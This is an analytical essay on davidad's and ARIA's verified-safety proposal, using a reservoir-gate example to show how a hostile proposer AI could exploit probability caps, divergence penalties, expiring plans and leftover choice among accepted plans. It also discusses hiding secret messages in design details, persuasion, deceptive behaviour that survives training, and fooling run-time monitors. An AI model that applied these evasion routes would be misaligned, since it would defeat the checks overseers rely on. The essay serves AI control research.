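No specification of this kind can demand certainty. davidad suggests capping the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%, because a proposer could otherwise keep raising the probability by gaining more power. But the cap leaves a 2% risk that a hostile proposer can use. Suppose every plan may carry up to a 2% chance of catastrophe. An ordinary proposer's plans might often be much safer than that, whereas a hostile proposer would aim for exactly 2% every time. After 35 such plans, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

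$$1 - 0.98^{35} \approx 0.51.$$

A limit on the rate of catastrophes over time is better than a limit per plan, because submitting more plans doesn't raise the number of catastrophes allowed. In one comment, davidad gives one catastrophe per millennium as an example of a reasonable threshold. A hostile proposer that reached this threshold would still cause a catastrophe in about one century in ten.

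### Staying close to a world without the AI

A plan may meet the specification by taking control of things unrelated to its task. davidad would therefore penalise divergence from the status quo, which he defines as a world in which no powerful AI system acts.

Suppose people already run the reservoir with a rule that releases 1 metre an hour when the water is at 6 metres or above. The operator could require that each hour's release stay within 1 metre of what this old rule would have released, given the same inflows. The old rule never releases more than 1 metre an hour, so an accepted plan can never release more than 2. The path then stays dry, even if the people who set the limit didn't know the path existed.

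In this example, the limit is a separate condition that the verifier checks. davidad instead puts the penalty in the score, where a proposer can offset it with better performance. Suppose a rule earns up to 10 points for sparing the gate, loses points for divergence, and passes with 5. A hostile proposer could design a rule that earns all 10 points, loses 5 for flooding the path, and still passes. If there is no pass mark, the proposer can ignore the penalty.

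ARIA has made a similar comparison part of the specification. Its first thesis gives the example of an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. Its second thesis keeps the comparison with doing nothing. A verifier can enforce such a bound against any proposer. But the bound covers only a harm named in the specification, so it doesn't protect against forgotten harms as a general limit on divergence would.

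A general limit on how far a plan may differ from the old rule has to be tight enough to prevent harm. In wet weather, the old rule may release 1 metre an hour for many hours. A plan could then release 2 metres an hour for three hours in a row and flood the meadow. Reducing the permitted difference to half a metre would prevent this but leave less room for improvement. If the permitted difference is zero, only the old rule passes. davidad considers paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing, the most likely way for his approach to fail.

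Penalising divergence can also have a perverse effect. If the world model predicts that a villager will stay at home, a plan that closes the path makes that prediction more certain to come true. davidad's remedy is Knightian uncertainty about human decisions, which leaves the plan no single prediction to enforce. One way to formalise this is to write $\tau_m(\pi)$ for the course of events under plan $\pi$ in model $m$, $\tau_m(\varnothing)$ for events if the AI does nothing, and $D$ for the difference between them. The verifier then requires

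$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} D\big(\tau_m(\pi), \tau_m(\varnothing)\big) \le d.$$

In one model the villager wants to walk, and in the other she wants to stay at home. The divergence is 1 if the plan changes what she does.

| Plan | She wants to walk | She wants to stay at home | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the path alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close the path | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pay her to walk | 0 | 1 | 1 |

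If $d$ is less than 1, only the plan that leaves her alone passes. The condition must hold for every model in the set, so a hostile proposer can't satisfy it by exploiting predictions of what the villager will probably do.

### The argument about persuasion

A reader of *A list of core AI safety problems* raised a harder case, in which AI-powered propaganda makes everyone "effectively insane". The reader doubted that anyone could specify this formally without first settling what people ought to value. davidad replied that he restricts the arguments a proposer may submit. He added that, unless someone misused the system, the divergence penalty and the uncertainty about human behaviour would steer the search away from propaganda.

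The reader then asked how he would define "divergence", and how the definition would stop an AI from interfering with people while letting it do its job. Almost any useful action indirectly affects people's lives, so the system would have to permit those effects while excluding propaganda.

Another participant, who admitted to not answering the questions directly, suggested that the AI might not need propaganda because the plan already requires global agreement to follow its proposals. They added that a time limit would make a plan less likely to involve changing people's values. Both points are reasonable if the proposer only wants to finish its task, but a hostile proposer might want to change people's minds for other reasons.

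The reader's objection is serious because the result depends on how the model represents people's reactions. If the model treats people's choices as unknown but unaffected by anything the AI writes, a persuasive message changes nothing in the model, so the verifier has no reason to reject it. If the model allows any reaction to anything the AI does, no useful plan passes, because someone might do something drastic on seeing the gate open. The modellers therefore still have to decide which kinds of influence to include when they use Knightian uncertainty.

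In other comments, davidad defines divergence more precisely. The definition takes all the ways events might go without the AI and keeps only those in which the goal is met. The AI's outcomes should resemble these. At the reservoir, they are the futures in which the level stays in range. If the path seldom floods in those futures, a plan that floods it three times a day diverges a great deal. This partly answers the reader, because a plan can make the changes its goal requires without a large penalty. But the comparison still takes place inside the model, so it can't detect persuasion that the model doesn't represent.

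davidad has also tried to define interference with a person directly, using what he calls "boundaries". The model includes a simplified account of a person, with the usual routes by which information reaches them and by which they act on the world. A plan violates the boundary if it makes this account a worse predictor of what happens to them. Imprisoning someone would usually be a violation, because the account says that people can walk from one street to the next. Ordinary speech would not.

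A hostile proposer could still do some harmful things without violating the definition. davidad says that exploiting a person's existing tendencies isn't a violation if the AI didn't corrupt them, and that adding more concrete around someone who is already effectively imprisoned isn't a further violation. He calls advertising a weak point, because the usual methods are already "pretty bad" and a model of typical human interactions would treat them as normal.

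He therefore suggests extra rules, including one that would bar autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Sandboxed supervisory AIs of roughly human ability would examine proposed actions and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. A proof checker can't make that judgement, so these supervisors would become part of the trusted base, and a more capable proposer might get a message past them.

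Some uses allow a stricter arrangement. davidad's example is robots that install solar panels and talk to people only through a highly structured script. A verifier could check that a robot never departs from the script, so the restriction works even against a hostile proposer. The proposer could still choose which permitted sentence the robot says and when.

### Plans that expire

Davidad proposes a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button, so that people can change course whenever a plan ends. The timer also gives a performance maximiser less reason to seek power, because it would have to benefit from that power before the time runs out.

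A hostile proposer may care about what happens later, whatever its training rewarded, but the operator can still enforce the limit by programming the gate's computer to stop following a rule after 30 days. People can then look at the results and add a clause to the specification before accepting another rule. The rule that releases 4 metres would flood the path about 90 times in those 30 days, unless someone complained and the operator withdrew it sooner.

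This is a good defence against damage that people notice and can repair, but it's much weaker against delayed damage. Suppose repeated large releases weaken the earth bank, which gives way a month after the plan has ended. The guarantee covered 30 days, and nothing went wrong in that time. The operator can require each plan to finish in a state from which the backup rule can take over, but this covers only the variables in the model, which don't include the bank's strength.

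The time limit may also be long enough for a policy to do a lot of harm before anyone reconsiders it. In 2022, davidad suggested that the top-level policy might run for decades, to give people time to solve a more ambitious version of the alignment problem. He also points out that people can change course only if the specification has kept most of them "physically and mentally intact", so the time limit is of little use if the specification has failed to prevent harmful persuasion.

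### Leaving the proposer less to choose

Many plans may still pass after all these restrictions. davidad has sketched a series of measures that limit what a proposer can do by choosing among those plans. He was concerned about secret messages, but the measures also restrict other ways a proposer could use that choice.

The strictest measure is to require the proposer to prove that its plan meets the specification and that no other plan does. A hostile proposer must then submit the same plan as an honest one or submit nothing.

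If the operator's question has only one correct answer, the proposer can't influence the result, but the result can still be harmful. For example, suppose the operator considers the 22 simple release rules that passed the original specification and asks for the smallest release, with ties going to the highest threshold. The only answer is to release 1 metre at 9 metres or above, which keeps the path dry. If the operator instead asks for the fewest gate openings and then the lowest threshold, the only answer is to release 4 metres at 6 metres or above, which floods the path.

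Many answers differ only in form. A plan with ten instructions that can go in any order can be written in more than 3.6 million ways. davidad would normalise such answers, for example by sorting the instructions, so that every version becomes the same file.

If that is too difficult, the system could hide the plan and let users ask only questions such as "next action please". The user would have to prove that a question has the same answer for every plan that counts as equivalent.

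For most real problems, there are also many acceptable plans that behave differently. davidad would try to prove an upper limit on their number. If there are $N$ of them, a proposer has

$$\log_2 N \ \text{ bits}$$

of choice. With 1,024 distinct accepted plans a day, it has 10 bits. davidad suggests that 2 bits a day might be acceptable, which would leave only four plans.

This restriction is severe. If the proposer could choose freely between two acceptable releases for each hour of a one-day reservoir plan, it would control 24 bits. To stay within 2 bits, it could make only two of those choices, and the specification would have to determine the other 22.

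The limit is a strong defence against secret messages. At 2 bits a day, a proposer could send at most 730 bits a year, or about 91 characters of ordinary computer text. A simpler version in davidad's 2023 list is to limit and penalise the complexity of plans so that a message the size of a superintelligence wouldn't fit.

Limiting bits does less to prevent harm from the plan itself, because a harmful plan can be short and a proposer can pick it from a very small set. Suppose one of the 1,024 accepted plans is disastrous. A hostile proposer will choose it. If new requirements cut the accepted plans to four but don't exclude the disastrous one, the hostile proposer will still choose it, so the worst case hasn't improved. For a proposer that picks at random, the chance of choosing the disastrous plan rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 4.

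Reducing the number of plans can help if the proposer has no influence over which ones remain. If one of 1,024 plans were disastrous and the operator drew four at random from the complete list, the draw would include the disastrous plan 0.4% of the time. But if 100 of the plans were disastrous, about a third of draws would include at least one.

### Limiting bias instead of number

davidad expects that there will often be too many acceptable plans for a limit on their number to be practical. The operator could then allow all of them but limit how strongly the proposer favours some over others. He would train the proposer as a GFlowNet, a type of neural network that learns to sample from many good answers instead of finding a single best one. The system would then bound how far its choices depart from an average over all correct behaviours. He says that he hasn't worked out all the details.

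The measure he has in mind is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the proposer picks behaviour $b$ with probability $P(b)$, and an unbiased sampler would pick it with probability $Q(b)$, the divergence is

$$\sum_b P(b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(b)}{Q(b)} \ \text{ bits}.$$

Take the 1,024 plans again, with one disaster among them, and suppose that an unbiased sampler would pick each plan equally often. If the limit is 2 bits, the proposer can't choose the disastrous plan every time, because that would cost 10 bits. Its best strategy is to choose that plan with some probability $p$ and otherwise pick evenly among the rest. The limit allows any $p$ that satisfies

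$$p \log_2(1024\,p) + (1-p)\log_2\!\left(\frac{1024\,(1-p)}{1023}\right) \le 2,$$

so $p$ can be as high as about 29%. Under the same limit every day, a hostile proposer would have about a 90% chance of causing the disaster within a week. To keep its chance below 1% a day, the operator would have to set the limit at about 0.02 bits.

Even a bias limit of zero wouldn't make the design safe, because an unbiased sampler would still pick the disastrous plan about once every three years. Limiting bias can at best make a hostile proposer behave like a random one, and whether that is safe enough depends on how many disastrous plans the specification allows.

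### Harmful messages in a verified design

davidad has acknowledged that a "truly malicious" AI system might put harmful messages into irrelevant details of an engineering design, and then prove that the design meets its safety specification. The proof would be valid, because the specification describes what the machine does and not what else someone might read in its plans. He worries about messages to people, to insecure computer systems and to equipment that makes DNA sequences.

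He expects enough fine-tuning with a GFlowNet objective to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The training would penalise needless complexity and any strong preference among equally complex designs. This is plausible for a system whose habits come from its training rewards. But a system that was already hostile might behave well during training and differently afterwards, so the operator would need a bound on the finished system's behaviour as well as the training penalty.

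davidad wanted to test this. He wrote that he would like to fund an experiment by the end of 2025, in the style of the "sleeper agents" research, in which trained-in deception survived safety training. There appears to be no public report of such an experiment, so it's unclear whether anyone carried it out.

On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled its plan to fund the machine-learning organisation, which wasn't due to start work until 2026. ARIA did not mention the experiment. davidad has since become ARIA's technical advisor on the programme. He may also consider the test less urgent than he did, since he says in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* that he is tempted to return to an early view that he was "just not worried about AI risk". His expectation that fine-tuning would be enough remains untested.

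### Watching the plan run

Once a plan is running, the operator can compare what happens with what the world model allows. ARIA's first thesis proposes monitoring sensor readings and estimates at run time, particularly those the safety certificate depends on. ARIA now describes this as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection in case the others fail.

At the reservoir, the monitor could work out each hour's inflow from the change in level and the amount released:

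$$w_t = x_{t+1} - x_t + u_t.$$

If the result is less than 0 or more than 1 metre, the model is wrong, and the monitor can raise an alarm and switch to the backup rule. This would catch a sudden leak or a gauge that misreads by several metres.

The monitor wouldn't catch the rule that floods the path. Suppose the level is 9 metres, the gate releases 4, and the next reading is 5.5. The monitor calculates an inflow of half a metre, which is normal. All its measurements match the model even though the path is under water. The model has no variable for the path, so no reading from the path could contradict it.

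The monitor therefore checks whether the model's predictions are true, but the harm here lies in something the model doesn't cover. Adding sensors helps only if someone has thought about where to put them and what they should show. A hostile proposer that knows which quantities the monitor compares can also look for a plan that keeps them all normal and does its damage elsewhere.

People may notice problems that the monitor can't detect. davidad would show them simulated consequences of plans to help them find safety properties missing from the specification. ARIA's first thesis also called for tools for writing new specifications when the existing ones fall short. A walker's complaint after the first flood would probably lead to a better specification, but only for later plans.
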